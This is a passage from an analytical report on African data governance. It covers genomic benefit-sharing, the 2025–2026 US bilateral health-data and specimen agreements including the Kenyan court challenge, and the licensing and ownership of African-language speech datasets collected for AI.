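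Few countries have given companies a reason to pay, and a company that contributes while its competitors do not only raises its own costs. Before ministers met at the next UN biodiversity conference, in Yerevan in October 2026, the COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources* reported that governments still disagreed about whether companies should pay on all their revenue or only on products that use sequence data, and whether the fund should start distributing money before they had refined the formula. The president's draft decision, published as the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, reaffirmed both rates and proposed a working group to develop the mechanism further.

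None of this would help the Nama, even if every company paid, because the parties to the convention decided in 1995 that it does not cover human genetic resources. They kept to that position when they adopted the Nagoya Protocol in 2010. Countries are negotiating over pathogens separately at the World Health Organization. Human DNA is left to data-protection and health-research law, ethics committees, and whatever terms universities put in their contracts.

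The exclusion has a good reason, since a state that owned its citizens' genomes as it owns its forests could sell access to the genomes of people who had refused, and the Nama live in more than one state. But it leaves each donor with little bargaining power. Donors can refuse consent, but they can hardly negotiate a royalty, because one genome, like one Facebook account, is worth little by itself. *Context of data sharing practices in collaborative human genomic research*, a systematic review, found studies in which researchers blamed the lack of standard benefit-sharing guidelines for exposing Africans to exploitation. Benefit-sharing in human genomics therefore depends mostly on what a funder or company chooses to offer.

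### Consent, return and control

Stellenbosch's claim that the donors' rights were breached is plausible but untested. The donors consented only to research, and the institute at least considered a commercial product. Whether the transfers broke the agreement depends on documents that are not public. If there was a breach, it was wrong but caused no obvious harm, because nobody has shown that the donors lost money or had their identities exposed. H3Africa's access rules make a similar dispute less likely, and no comparable complaint about its data has become prominent.

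No one has reported that the Nama donors received any money or product. H3Africa gave African universities laboratories, degrees and a head start on publication, a much larger return than in any earlier case, but most of it went to scientists and institutions. The 118,065 participants may eventually benefit from better tests and treatment, but they have no claim on income from either.

African institutions have more control over H3Africa's data than Nigerian users have over Meta's, because a mostly African committee can refuse a request from Cambridge or Shanghai. The committee has authority only over existing data. The NIH and Wellcome decided how long to fund further collection, and many of the studies stopped following their participants when the funding ended.

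## The United States health agreements of 2025 and 2026

H3Africa's American money paid for research, but most American health spending in Africa pays for ordinary health care, including HIV medicines, malaria nets and nurses' salaries. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze PEPFAR, the American HIV programme. Many of its activities were still suspended that December, according to *The US Bilateral Specimen Sharing Agreement in the Proposed PEPFAR MOUs* (2025), a brief from South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries. The administration also dismantled USAID, the main American aid agency. It then offered governments new agreements that tie health aid to health data and, in many cases, to samples of dangerous pathogens. By 19 November 2026, 36 countries had signed, according to Think Global Health. Of these, 25 are in Africa, according to *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements*,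 a list kept by Public Citizen, an American consumer-rights organisation.

### The strategy and its standard agreement

The U.S. State Department released its *America First Global Health Strategy* on 18 September 2025. In the foreword, Secretary of State Marco Rubio promises to stop outbreaks before they reach the United States, sign agreements that serve American interests while saving lives, and help export American health products.

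American negotiators work from a template, the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Understanding*, which campaigners made public. Under the template, the United States keeps paying in full during 2026 for the medicines, tests and other supplies it already funds. Its share then falls each year until the end of 2030, while the partner government buys more of the supplies and moves American-funded health workers onto its own payroll. All the American money is "subject to the availability of funds".

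The two governments also set yearly targets, such as the number of people on HIV treatment and the number of young children who die of malaria. The partner country must detect a suspected outbreak within seven days and notify the United States within one more day. If it does worse than its starting figures, misses the outbreak targets or fails to pay its promised share, the United States may cut or end the funding. The template gives the partner country no equivalent remedy if the United States provides less money than it promised.

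Checking these targets requires a lot of data. The template names the software each country will use for patient records, laboratories, pharmacies and disease surveillance, and the United States helps pay for it. The partner country promises to penalise or reward clinics so that 90% of patient visits are recorded in the electronic system within two years of its introduction. American auditors may inspect up to 5% of clinics, laboratories and programmes, including ones they choose themselves. They may also ask for data to confirm that no American money pays for abortions.

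Two annexes cover longer-term sharing, one of health data and one of pathogen samples. The template proposes 25 years for each, with the number in brackets for negotiation. Under a separate clause, a country that fails to share either could lose aid.

Public Citizen's *America First Global Health Agreements Negotiation Tracker* compared nine signed agreements with the template and found wide differences in their rules on data, specimens and penalties, often with no clear reason. Outsiders have had trouble making such comparisons. According to Human Rights Watch's *2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements*, the State Department posted five African agreements in March 2026 and took them down days later. It has since published more of the main texts and some of the specimen agreements, but none of the data-sharing agreements, which set the rules for patient records.

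### Who may see Kenyan health data

Kenya's data-sharing agreement is an exception because the Ministry of Health had put it online by January 2026. It runs for seven years, not 25. According to People Daily, the two governments jointly list the data systems it covers, the kinds of data, the level of access and the authorised users. The data may be used only to carry out the main agreement, known as the Cooperation Framework.

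Most of the data should be aggregate, meaning totals rather than individual records. An American official might see how many people in Kisumu County collected HIV medicine in March, but not their names. The Standard's *Kenya to share only aggregate health data with U.S. under Sh323bn deal* quotes a clause that promises aggregate data from dashboards and reporting tools, and reports that the United States would put $175 million into Kenya's data systems.

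However, the agreement does not rule out sharing individual records. Kenya undertook to minimise the release of identifiable information and to provide only what the framework's aims require, but the text leaves officials to decide what is necessary. Totals can also identify people when groups are very small, for example if a rural clinic reports one pregnant teenager with HIV.

Kenya formally kept ownership of the data, and Kenyan law prevails if it conflicts with American law. JURIST's *Kenya’s Health Data Deal With the US* (2026) calls this a win for Kenya, because the United States has no general data-protection law of comparable strength. But Kenya would struggle to enforce its law against officials in Washington who already held a copy.

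Commentators disagree about whether the Kenya–US agreement restricts secondary use of health data. *Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement*, a journal article, finds that the agreement expressly prohibits any use beyond the framework's purposes. Munga and Mosero (2026), in *Kenya’s Health Deal Is a Stress Test*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, find no binding restriction on secondary use, no clear limit on passing data to others and no safeguard against combining it with other datasets. They fear that the data could be used for drug research or AI training without Kenya's knowledge.

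The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of data in mind. Munga and Mosero are especially concerned about pathogen data under the main framework, while the prohibition is about data from health programmes. The framework's purposes, which cover surveillance and outbreak response, are also broad enough that a prohibition on other uses might exclude little. Neither side disputes that enforcement is weak. The American template has a similar problem. Under it, neither party may pass on the other's information or use it for new purposes without written consent, but there are exceptions for contractors and for anything the law requires, and the template states that it creates no legal obligations.

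None of this gives Kenya a share in what others make from its data. Munga and Mosero report that the framework leaves benefit-sharing to be negotiated later, case by case. Kenya would then be bargaining while depending on the other side for medicines.

### Samples and sequences

When a new disease appears, laboratories need specimens, such as a swab or blood sample from a patient, to identify the pathogen and read its genetic sequence. Other laboratories can then use the sequence to design tests and vaccines without handling the specimen.

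Under the U.S. Government's *Model Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025), a country must start sending specimens and related data within five days of an American request. The United States may pass them to up to ten American organisations outside government that can help develop tests, drugs or vaccines. American law governs how the recipients handle them. If the country ends the agreement, the United States may keep using everything it has received.

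In return, the United States makes one promise, which applies only if a product comes "primarily" from the country's specimens. It will place the country's request directly behind American domestic need and make its best efforts to supply the product for no more than the US government pays. Developers often use samples from several countries, so it could be hard to show that a vaccine came primarily from one of them.

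The price promise may not help much either. The US government paid $19.50 a dose for its first order of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. Two doses at that price for all of Kenya's roughly 57 million people would cost about $2.2 billion, nearly as much as the two governments together pledged under the five-year health agreement. The model agreement has no terms on royalties, patents, technology transfer or credit for the scientists who found the pathogen. Public Citizen (2026) reviewed seven signed specimen agreements and found that governments had won only minimal changes to the benefit clause and none to the clause on sharing with industry.

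Under the template, a country can leave the specimen agreement with a year's notice once the main health agreement has lapsed or either side has ended it. On the template's dates, that would be possible from 2031. Until then, the only way out is to end the health agreement as well, which means giving up the aid. These terms are less rigid than critics often suggest when they say, as Devex's *US template for bilateral health deals bypasses WHO pandemic negotiations* does, that the agreements lock countries in for decades.

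Kenya did not sign a specimen agreement. *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal* (Jerving, 2025) quotes Ouma Oluga, the senior official at the health ministry, on the American request, "Wait a minute, we will not do it." Kenya agreed to share outbreak data on request if its regulators approved. Nigeria signed a specimen agreement, whose terms include the five-day deadline and sharing with American entities, according to *Kenyan Court Voids $2.45 Billion U.S. Health Deal* (allAfrica, 2026), a Premium Times article.

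### The Kenyan court case

Kenya was the first country to sign. On 4 December 2025 Rubio and Musalia Mudavadi, Kenya's prime cabinet secretary, signed the framework in Washington. The United States pledged $1.6 billion over five years and Kenya about $850 million. The Kenyan government published the terms only after signing, when public protest had already begun.

The Consumer Federation of Kenya (COFEK) and Okiya Omtatah, an opposition senator who often sues the government, petitioned the High Court within days. Justice Bahati Mwamuye first suspended only the parts of the framework that allowed the transfer of medical or sensitive personal data, as The Standard's *Why court has barred US-Kenya Sh207 billion deal* reported.

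On 19 December, in *Okoiti v Prime Cabinet Secretary And Cabinet For Foreign and Diaspora Affairs* (2025), Justice Mwita of the High Court of Kenya suspended the rest. Omtatah had argued that the framework was in effect a treaty, which needed public consultation and Parliament's approval, and that medical data belongs to patients, who alone may agree to share it. The government replied that the framework was not binding and that the case was premature because nobody had yet put it into effect. It added that the abrupt end of direct American funding had threatened medicines, staff and data systems. Justice Mwita did not decide who was right, but held that the court had to act early because later orders could not undo a breach of rights.

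COFEK later tried to withdraw its petition, and the Katiba Institute objected. In April 2026 Justice Patricia Nyaundi refused the withdrawal because courts must keep control of cases brought in the public interest, according to Capital FM's *Court blocks COFEK bid to withdraw US-Kenya health data case* (2026).

In May the Court of Appeal lifted the suspension, so the government could go ahead while the case continued. The court promised to give its reasons on 30 October (Capital FM, 2026). In its October ruling, it let the agreement continue, citing the need to protect essential health programmes and their patients. Justice Mwita had weighed the risk of sharing data, while the appeal judges weighed the risk of a gap in HIV treatment, and either may cause irreversible harm. The appeal judges might have reduced both risks by restoring Justice Mwamuye's narrower order, which had stopped the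 data transfers but not the funding. But the United States could then have cut the aid if its agreement made funding depend on the data.

On 8 December 2026 Justice Nyaundi declared the framework and the data-sharing agreement unconstitutional and void with immediate effect. The first accounts of the judgment differ on the reasons:

- KELIN's *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026), a notice from a Kenyan health-rights organisation, names only Article 10 of the constitution, which requires public participation, transparency and accountability. KELIN posted it that morning, before the court had released the written judgment.
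- New Vision's *Court declares US-Kenya health deal unconstitutional* (2026) adds that the government had not met the legal requirement for a data-protection assessment, and quotes the judge as finding a breach of "a mandatory statutory provision".
- The Associated Press, as Premium Times relays it, reported that the clauses allowing the sharing of medical data themselves breached the constitution.
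- allAfrica's *Govt to Appeal Ruling Declaring $2.5 Billion U.S. Health Deal Unconstitutional* (2026), a Capital FM article, reports that the judge faulted the safeguards for health data and noted that the agreement allowed the sharing of personal information in some circumstances.

The judgment very probably rests on more than the lack of public participation, since the quotation about a mandatory provision refers to data protection. It is less clear whether the judge objected to the terms themselves. If the faults were only procedural, the government could hold hearings, carry out the assessment and sign the same text again, but if the data clauses are unconstitutional, it would have to renegotiate them.

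The judge also called health data a national strategic asset and said the government could not share it with another country without constitutional safeguards and public oversight. This goes beyond the usual reasoning of data-protection law, because it treats the records as belonging in some sense to the country as well as to each patient. The judge also rejected the government's description of the framework and, according to KELIN, considered it a binding bilateral agreement, though not a treaty.

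The Attorney General and the data-protection regulator asked for a 30-day delay, and the judge refused. The regulator had opposed Worldcoin in court, but this time it made the request alongside the government, whose own data transfers were at issue. Health minister Aden Duale said the government would appeal and would comply with the judgment in the meantime. He told patients to keep taking their medicines and said services would continue. News reports of the judgment did not make clear how the government would replace the American money, or whether any Kenyan data had gone to the United States in the seven months since the Court of Appeal's first order.

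Chinese state media covered the case. Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026) reported the petitioners' warning of permanent harm and COFEK's argument that Kenyan courts could not recall data once it had left the country. Its facts match those in other reports, and its main omission is the two governments' replies. China competes with the United States for influence in Africa, which gives its media a reason to publicise an American setback. The broadcaster CGTN (2026) also reported the Court of Appeal's order in May, which favoured the United States.

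### Refusals and revised terms

Zimbabwe and Ghana withdrew from their negotiations, citing concerns about data and biological specimens, according to the Center for Global Development, an American think tank. Neither appears on Public Citizen's list of signatories. Zimbabwe objected even though it had agreed in 2018 to build a face database with a Chinese company. A government may guard its control over national data without giving much weight to its citizens' privacy. However, in September 2026 the HIV campaign group Health GAP warned in a report that failing to reach a deal would lead to the collapse of health services in Zimbabwe.

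Zambia held out longer before signing. Its agreement was due in December 2025, but the talks stalled after the United States linked the aid to access to copper and cobalt, as Health Policy Watch reported. Zambia's negotiators also questioned a commitment to share data for up to 25 years in exchange for five years of aid, according to Munga and Mosero. Health GAP's *Zambia’s Draft Memorandum of Understanding With the U.S. Government* cites a New York Times report on a State Department memo arguing that Washington should be ready to withhold HIV treatment "on a massive scale" to break the deadlock.

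By July 2026 minerals were no longer the main obstacle. Lloyd Mulenga, the health ministry's director of infectious diseases, said in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Lloyd Mulenga, M.B.Ch.B., Ph.D., on Zambia’s MOU talks* (2026) that data and specimen sharing were holding up the deal. Zambia signed on 8 October, reportedly on revised terms without the clauses on patient data and specimens. If so, this is the best evidence that the United States can fund health care without such clauses. But reaching agreement took ten months, during which patients faced the threat of losing treatment.

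Senegal signed its agreement in March 2026. Munga and Mosero quote the press release as saying that the agreement does not "give the U.S. access to private patient data" and that Senegalese law still governs data protection. They see this as a sign that Washington was already adjusting its approach. The assurance is narrower than Zambia's reported terms, because it leaves room for sharing aggregated data and pathogen samples. Because it was made in a press release, its force depends on the terms of the agreement itself.

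Most governments accepted terms closer to the American proposal. The Democratic Republic of the Congo signed on 26 February 2026, and allAfrica's *DR Congo Signs $1.2bn US Health Deal* (2026) contrasts its decision with the refusals in Zambia and Zimbabwe that month.

### The American case and the value of the aid

American officials say the agreements are less intrusive than critics suggest. State Department spokesperson Mignon Houston said the data belongs to the Kenyan government and Kenyan privacy law protects it, according to allAfrica's *U.S. Says Only Epidemiological Data Will Be Shared Amid Privacy Fears* (2025). The American embassy in Nairobi said it would see aggregated data, not identifiable records, according to Semafor.

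The strongest argument for sharing some data is accountability. If the United States buys HIV medicine for a country, Congress can reasonably ask how many people received it and whether they got better. Without checking, the United States could be paying for medicines that officials had stolen. The agreements also address an old complaint that American aid often went through private organisations that ran their own clinics and reporting systems outside the recipient government's control. They transfer more of the money and the data systems to the health ministry.

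Early warning also benefits everyone, so a country that sends samples quickly may protect its own people as well as Americans. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and vaccine developers began work within days.

The aid is large. The table uses approximate populations of 57 million for Kenya, 237 million for Nigeria and 112 million for the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

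| Country | US pledge over five years | Country's own pledge | Country's share of the total | US money per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | $1.6 billion | $850 million | 35% | about $5.60 |
| Nigeria | $2.08 billion | about $3 billion | 59% | about $1.80 |
| DR Congo | $900 million | $300 million | 25% | about $1.60 |

The amounts per person understate how much the aid matters, because the money goes largely to people with HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, some of whom would die without it. Kenya would have received more per person from the United States than Nigeria, even though Nigeria agreed to share specimens and Kenya did not. The size of the pledge therefore does not appear to be a price for data, and probably depends more on past programmes and the number of patients.

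Accountability justifies only part of what the template asks for. Counting patients on treatment requires programme data for as long as the funding lasts, and perhaps a year or two longer for audits. Kenya's seven years roughly fit this purpose, but 25 years do not. Accountability does not explain the request for specimens, because a sample of a new virus cannot show where the medicines went. The case for sharing specimens is protection against epidemics, which the template could have dealt with separately, but it makes the medicines depend on sharing both data and specimens.

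Defenders of this link can say that the United States owes no country aid and may attach whatever conditions it likes. The tokens that Kenyans received for iris scans raised a similar issue, but that offer left people with more options than before. Whether the health agreements do the same depends on the baseline. They are a generous offer compared with no American aid, but they look more like a demand compared with 2024, when PEPFAR was already paying for treatment on which patients had come to rely, because the United States first stopped or threatened the supply and then set terms for continuing it. People who have started HIV treatment cannot safely wait while governments negotiate. A donor that has encouraged them to depend on it has at least a duty to give them time to find another source, but the State Department memo on Zambia proposed to exploit that dependence.

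### The pathogen system at the WHO

The World Health Organization's members have been designing a different way to share samples. The Pandemic Agreement they adopted in May 2025 calls for a pathogen access and benefit-sharing system (PABS), which responds to the gap the Nagoya Protocol left for genetic sequences. Countries would quickly share samples and sequences of pathogens with pandemic potential, and manufacturers that join would sign contracts with the WHO and provide benefits in return.

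| | PABS under the Pandemic Agreement | US model specimen agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the material | A network that the WHO coordinates | The US government and up to ten American organisations |
| What manufacturers owe | In a pandemic, a target of 20% of production for the WHO, at least half of it as a donation | No direct obligation |
| What the supplying country gets | Products according to public-health need, whether or not they came from its samples | A place behind American domestic need, if the product came primarily from its samples |
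| State of play | Detailed rules unfinished in mid-2026 | In force in several African countries |

The Pandemic Agreement left the details of PABS to an annex, and governments cannot sign the agreement until they adopt the annex. In July 2026 Public Citizen was still comparing the American contracts with a proposal that African governments and their allies made in the talks. The United States has left the WHO and objected to the pathogen rules as an infringement of its sovereignty. Munga and Mosero find this ironic because several African governments raised the same objection to the American agreements.

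The American agreements do not prohibit countries from also sharing samples with the WHO, as the South Centre acknowledges, but they give the United States priority. The model agreement also provides that no multilateral arrangement may prejudice a country's duties under it.

The larger danger to PABS is that companies may no longer need it. Suppose a new strain of influenza appears in Nigeria. Under PABS, a vaccine maker would have a reason to sign a contract with the WHO and set aside part of its production in order to get the strain. If Nigeria also sends the strain to Washington within five days, an American company can get it there without any obligation to the WHO. The United States can also ask Nigeria to put the sequence in a public database, which would let companies everywhere avoid a contract, as they can under the Nagoya Protocol. Open publication is good for science, but it removes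 African countries' main source of bargaining power.

Still, PABS does not yet offer an alternative to the American terms. A health minister who rejected them in 2026 gave up money for medicines that year in return for a share of future vaccines, under rules that governments had not finished writing.

### Breach, return and bargaining

The Kenyan High Court found that the government had broken the law by failing to consult the public and, on most accounts, by failing to assess the risks to personal data. The breach was by Kenya's government, not the United States, and nobody has shown that an identifiable patient's record reached American officials. Other African governments may have similar duties, because most signatories have data-protection laws, but their courts have not yet ruled on the agreements.

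African countries receive something far more valuable in return under these agreements than in any of the earlier cases. The aid pays for treatment that keeps people alive, and it reaches patients more directly than H3Africa's laboratories or a fine on Meta. But the aid lasts only as long as the agreement, while some of the data and samples could remain useful for decades. If a company makes a profitable drug from a Nigerian specimen, Nigeria's contract gives it a place in the queue to buy the drug but no share of the income.

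The United States wrote the first draft of every agreement, and its power to withdraw funding gave it the stronger position. Kenya still cut the term from 25 years to seven and refused the specimen agreement, and Zambia appears to have won more by waiting. Ghana and Zimbabwe withdrew from negotiations. Patients had much less influence than their governments. Kenya's government signed without consulting them, and it took a year of litigation, which one of the petitioners tried to abandon, to establish that it should have consulted them.

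## Recordings and texts in African languages used to train AI

People who record their own language for AI developers usually volunteer and give consent, and they are often paid, so the complaint about missing consent mostly doesn't apply to them. The Kenyan government, by contrast, agreed to share health data without asking patients.

Developers want this data because speech recognition (software that turns speech into text), translation programs and chatbots all learn from examples, and few are available in African languages. The continent has more than 2,000 languages. Kenya has over 60, and more than 50 of them have no public digital resources at all, according to *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026). A company needs recordings before it can offer farming advice or banking by phone in Dholuo to customers who may not read easily, and so does a Kenyan university or start-up.

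### How developers gather it

The cheapest method is web crawling, in which a program copies text from websites without asking the writers' permission. It finds little text in most African languages. *Building African Voices* (2022) collected Luo and Suba text from sources that included folklore, theses and social media, and used all the Suba text it found because there was so little. Religious recordings are another common source, but speech software trained mostly on scripture performs badly on everyday speech.

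Volunteers also supply recordings through Common Voice, a platform run by the American non-profit Mozilla, where they read sentences aloud and check each other's recordings. The platform has more than 19,000 hours in 290 languages, but the hours are spread very unevenly. Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, has over 1,183 checked hours. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) examined a release in which six South African languages together had nine hours from 28 speakers.

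The largest recent collections pay people and work through African universities. WAXAL, which Google funded and helped run, gathered more than 14,000 hours of speech between 2021 and 2024. African Next Voices, which the Gates Foundation funds with support from Meta, has teams in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Mali. Both ask speakers to describe a picture, because spontaneous speech resembles the way people will talk to a phone service.

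### One recording, from speaker to model

The Kenyan part of African Next Voices, led from Maseno University, contains 3,005 hours from 4,677 speakers of Dholuo, Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Maasai and Somali. A local organiser, often a respected figure in the community, invites a Dholuo speaker to take part. She agrees to the terms in an app and gives her identity and phone numbers so that the project can pay her. Many participants disliked giving these numbers. At this point, Kenyan law gives her rights over her personal data.

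The speaker reads sentences aloud, or talks for up to 90 seconds about a picture, often of farming. Other speakers check the recordings, and she earns 2,000 shillings (about $16) for each hour they accept. An accepted hour of reading takes 800 to 1,000 sentences. Reviewers rejected 6% to 17% of the spontaneous recordings, depending on the language. At 2,000 shillings an hour, the speakers of the whole dataset earned about 6 million shillings ($46,000) in total, or roughly $10 each.

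The project replaces her name with a number, stores her identity details separately and pays someone to transcribe her speech. It then decides what others may do with the recording. The project released the dataset on Hugging Face, an American company's website for sharing AI data and models, under the Creative Commons licence CC BY 4.0. This licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the material if they credit the creators. A request form records who wants access, whereas H3Africa's access committee can turn applicants down. A statement prohibits surveillance, discrimination and exploitation, but it may have little legal force because CC BY itself allows any use.

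A developer who trains a model on the recordings owns the model and owes the project only credit. Meta appears to be one such developer. It supported African Next Voices, and *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), the paper on Meta's speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, includes the project among the partner-made datasets it describes. If the speaker later withdraws her consent, Maseno can delete its copy, but, as with the Kenyan iris scans, deletion does not change trained models. A Kenyan company can also benefit from Meta's recogniser, but only because Meta chose to publish it.

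### How badly AI handles languages with little data

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate:

*word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + invented words) ÷ words spoken*

If a farmer says ten words and the software gets two wrong, drops one and adds one, the word error rate is 40%. The rate can exceed 100%, because software not trained on a language sometimes produces long strings of words that the speaker never said.

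In *WAXAL* (2026), Diack, Nelson and colleagues, a team from Google and its partners, tested three models on 19 African languages. They then trained each model further on WAXAL recordings and tested it on speakers who were not in the training data. The table shows the error rate before and after this further training.

| Language | Whisper (OpenAI) | Gemma 3n (Google) | MMS (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|
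| Luganda | 108% → 24% | 90% → 27% | 35% → 19% |
| Lingala | 103% → 33% | 71% → 41% | 29% → 33% |
| Amharic | 152% → 93% | 86% → 41% | 57% → 48% |
| Ikposo | 109% → 78% | 104% → 81% | not supported → 76% |
| Average of 19 languages | 123% → 51% | 98% → 43% | 51% → 42% |

Before fine-tuning, Whisper and Gemma were useless in most of these languages, while Meta's model, designed for languages with little data, did much better. Even after fine-tuning, the models made four or five errors for every ten words. This error rate somewhat overstates the problem, since a Luganda or Shona word can carry as much meaning as an English phrase, and one wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error. The three models date from 2023 to 2025, and the best systems of late 2026 probably make fewer mistakes.

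Training on more recordings has improved speech recognition in South African languages. Marivate and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Whisper on Swivuriso, the roughly 3,000 hours of recordings in seven languages that make up the South African part of African Next Voices. The error rate for Setswana fell from 223% to 13%. For isiXhosa, it was 40% after training on 50 hours and 24% after 250. A model trained on older recordings of people reading aloud had an error rate of 14% on similar recordings but 71% on Swivuriso.

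These figures measure what speakers lose when data is kept closed. A Setswana speaker who dictates a message to a system that hasn't been tuned for the language gets nonsense, and will keep getting it until someone shares enough Setswana speech to train on.

### The case for and against open licences

Legal scholars Chijioke Okorie of the University of Pretoria and Melissa Omino of Strathmore University argue in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (2025) that it is unfair to offer unequal users identical licence terms. They illustrate this with an invented story based on conversations with African researchers. Four friends and their collaborators spend months building a dataset in 20 languages. Their funder releases it under CC0, a Creative Commons tool that waives all rights. A global company then turns it into a translation product that local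 schools cannot afford.

Tarkowski (2026) also argues, in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing*, that a rich company can launch a product and win customers while African developers are still raising money to train theirs. This is plausible, but so far it is supported more by illustrations than by known cases of African firms losing their market this way.

The opposing argument is that data does not run out. If Google trains on Dholuo recordings, a start-up in Kisumu still has them, and it may be better off with the recordings and a powerful rival than with neither. Some evidence suggests that people outside the big companies use open data. For example, CMU Africa, the Rwandan campus of Carnegie Mellon University, supported *WaxalNet* (2026), which adapts speech recognition to 19 African languages.

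*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers working on Oshiwambo, a language of Namibia and Angola, produced more than 5,000 sentences with English translations. They did not release them because they could find no African-centred licence that would benefit the people who had created the data. The creators kept control of the sentences, but nobody else can use them to build translation software.

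### Masakhane and shared credit

Masakhane, a community of researchers working on African languages, focuses on the people who make the data. Its authorship guidelines allow people who contribute data or lived experience to become authors of a paper, alongside those who write code or run experiments, according to The IPKat (2024), an intellectual-property law blog. A translator who corrects Igbo sentences can therefore be an author of the paper that uses them. One Masakhane paper on machine translation, from 2020, has nearly 50 authors. The blog also describes a "split sheet", borrowed from songwriting, that records each contributor's role and percentage share in a dataset.

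Masakhane has a clear record of giving contributors credit and research experience, but it asks little of outsiders who use its data. Its projects on translation and on recognising names in text used the CC BY licence, which requires only attribution from a company. The copyright holders could enforce that requirement but could not demand money.

### The Nwulite Obodo licence

Okorie, Omino and their colleagues launched the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) in Dakar in September 2024. They wrote it to require more from users in richer countries. Everyone must credit the creators and share adapted versions of the data under the same licence. Users in countries that the World Bank classes as high-income must also provide a benefit chosen by the dataset's provider before they use the data. It could be money, computing time, training or a place in the project.

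Oddly, the dividing line would require a small Portuguese university to provide a benefit but not Alibaba, because the World Bank does not classify China as a high-income country. Accounts of what African users may do also conflict. Okorie and Omino write that they may not sell products made from the data, either in Africa or in other developing countries. CIPIT's *NOODL*, a project page from Omino's research centre, says only that they must keep the data within developing countries and share it on the same terms. Tarkowski finds no general limit on commercial use in the licence. A Kenyan start-up could not tell from these accounts whether it may sell a Dholuo dictation app in Kisumu, although the licence is supposed to help businesses of this kind.

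The dataset's provider has to enforce the licence, but would first have to discover that a company had used the data, and companies rarely publish full lists of what they train on. Tarkowski treats enforcement as an open question and knows of only one dataset under the licence, the DhoNam collection of Dholuo speech, whose contributors chose NOODL in workshops at Maseno. *Mafoko* (2025), a collection of South African terminology, also uses it. There is no published record of a richer user providing money or services for either dataset.

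### The Esethu licence

Lelapa AI, a South African company, took ideas from NOODL for its Esethu licence but chose to favour African companies specifically. Anyone may use data under the licence for research. Commercial users need a separate agreement and must pay a fee, which Lelapa waives for African companies. A company counts as African if it has its registration and headquarters in an African country, or if its largest shareholding is African. The commercial agreement requires that all proceeds pay for new recordings in isiXhosa or another African language. This gives speakers paid work, but they probably could not enforce the agreement themselves, because the parties to it are the organisations behind the dataset.

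The first dataset under the licence has ten hours of isiXhosa from eight speakers. Rajab and colleagues project that licence income could expand it to 893 hours in a year. They assume that monthly income starts at 1% of the original cost and grows by 20% each quarter. The first year's income would then be about 16% of the original cost, enough to record one or two more hours at the same cost per hour. The projection must therefore depend on something else, such as much cheaper recording or much higher income. In December 2025, ten months after Rajab and colleagues published the projection, Marivate and colleagues still listed the dataset with its original eight speakers. No licence income has been reported.

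Dataset owners who use either licence have a weak bargaining position, because millions of people speak these languages and a company can pay some of them to make new recordings. At the Kenyan project's rates, speakers would earn about $11,500 for 750 hours. Transcription and review would bring the wage bill to about $60,000, if those rates are per hour of audio. No company would pay much more for a licence than it would cost to collect the data itself, and it need not pay anything if a similar dataset is free. For example, Lilian Wanzare of Maseno led both the DhoNam dataset, under NOODL, and the Kenyan part of African Next Voices, which offers 723 hours of Dholuo under CC BY, so a company that wants to avoid NOODL's terms can use the second dataset.

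### Who owns WAXAL and African Next Voices

Google's African partners in the WAXAL speech dataset, including Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Ghana, "retained full ownership of the collected data", according to Diack and colleagues. But the dataset is on Google's Hugging Face page under a CC BY licence, which lets anyone use it free if they give credit. The owners cannot revoke the licence for people who follow its terms, so they cannot refuse a user or, in practice, charge for the data. Only 10–17% of the speech recordings have transcripts. Learning from the rest takes a great deal of computing power, so the largest companies are best placed to use them.

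Africans gained mostly work, experience and credit from WAXAL. The project paid its transcribers well above the local average, and about two dozen people at African institutions are co-authors of the paper. Anyone, including an African competitor of Google, can use the data for free.

The universities in African Next Voices also chose open terms. The South African team placed its recordings on Hugging Face, on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and on Zenodo, an archive run by the European physics laboratory CERN. *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025) reports that the project recorded 512 speakers and about 423 hours of Bambara in Mali. Users must give credit, and the teams could in principle enforce that requirement.

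Marivate and colleagues concede that a standard open licence does little for community control. Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI and helped to write the Esethu paper, so he knew the alternatives well, but he still chose CC BY for a much larger dataset. Funders may partly explain such choices. Okorie, quoted by Tarkowski, says that funders in Africa have enormous influence over how researchers share data and typically require CC0. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) also raises the concern that companies that require unrestricted data may avoid benefit-sharing licences.

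### Consent, payment and control

There is no known breach of speakers' rights in the paid and volunteer projects. In most of the recordings, people describe a market or answer a question about fertiliser, and they knew that others would use the recordings. The South African team's identity checks were more intrusive than the recordings, since they required an identity document and a face scan to prevent fraud. A voice can also identify the speaker, and software can copy it. This matters most for the 103 people who made WAXAL's studio recordings, which anyone may use to build a synthetic voice. They agreed to this, though they may not have foreseen every use. Developers also copied text from websites without the writers' agreement, but much of that text was already public, so the writers' complaint is more about copyright than privacy.

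The complaint therefore has to be about value and control. The people recorded received modest pay, and the public received free datasets and better software. Barrett, Okolo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 documents in *African Data Ethics* and recommend also compensating the people behind the data from the economic gains. It is hard to say who those people are. Fewer than 1,200 people recorded Dholuo for African Next Voices, but more than four million speak it, and all of them could gain from a good Dholuo assistant or lose from an expensive one. Paying the people recorded more per hour would not give the other speakers a share.

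African researchers had more control here than in most of the earlier cases. They chose many of the languages, wrote the prompts, set the pay and, for at least three datasets, adopted a licence under which some foreign users are expected to give something in return. But foreign funders paid for the largest collections, and under the open licences those collections carry, nobody in Africa can refuse a user or negotiate a price.

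## Who owns the computing power that processes African data

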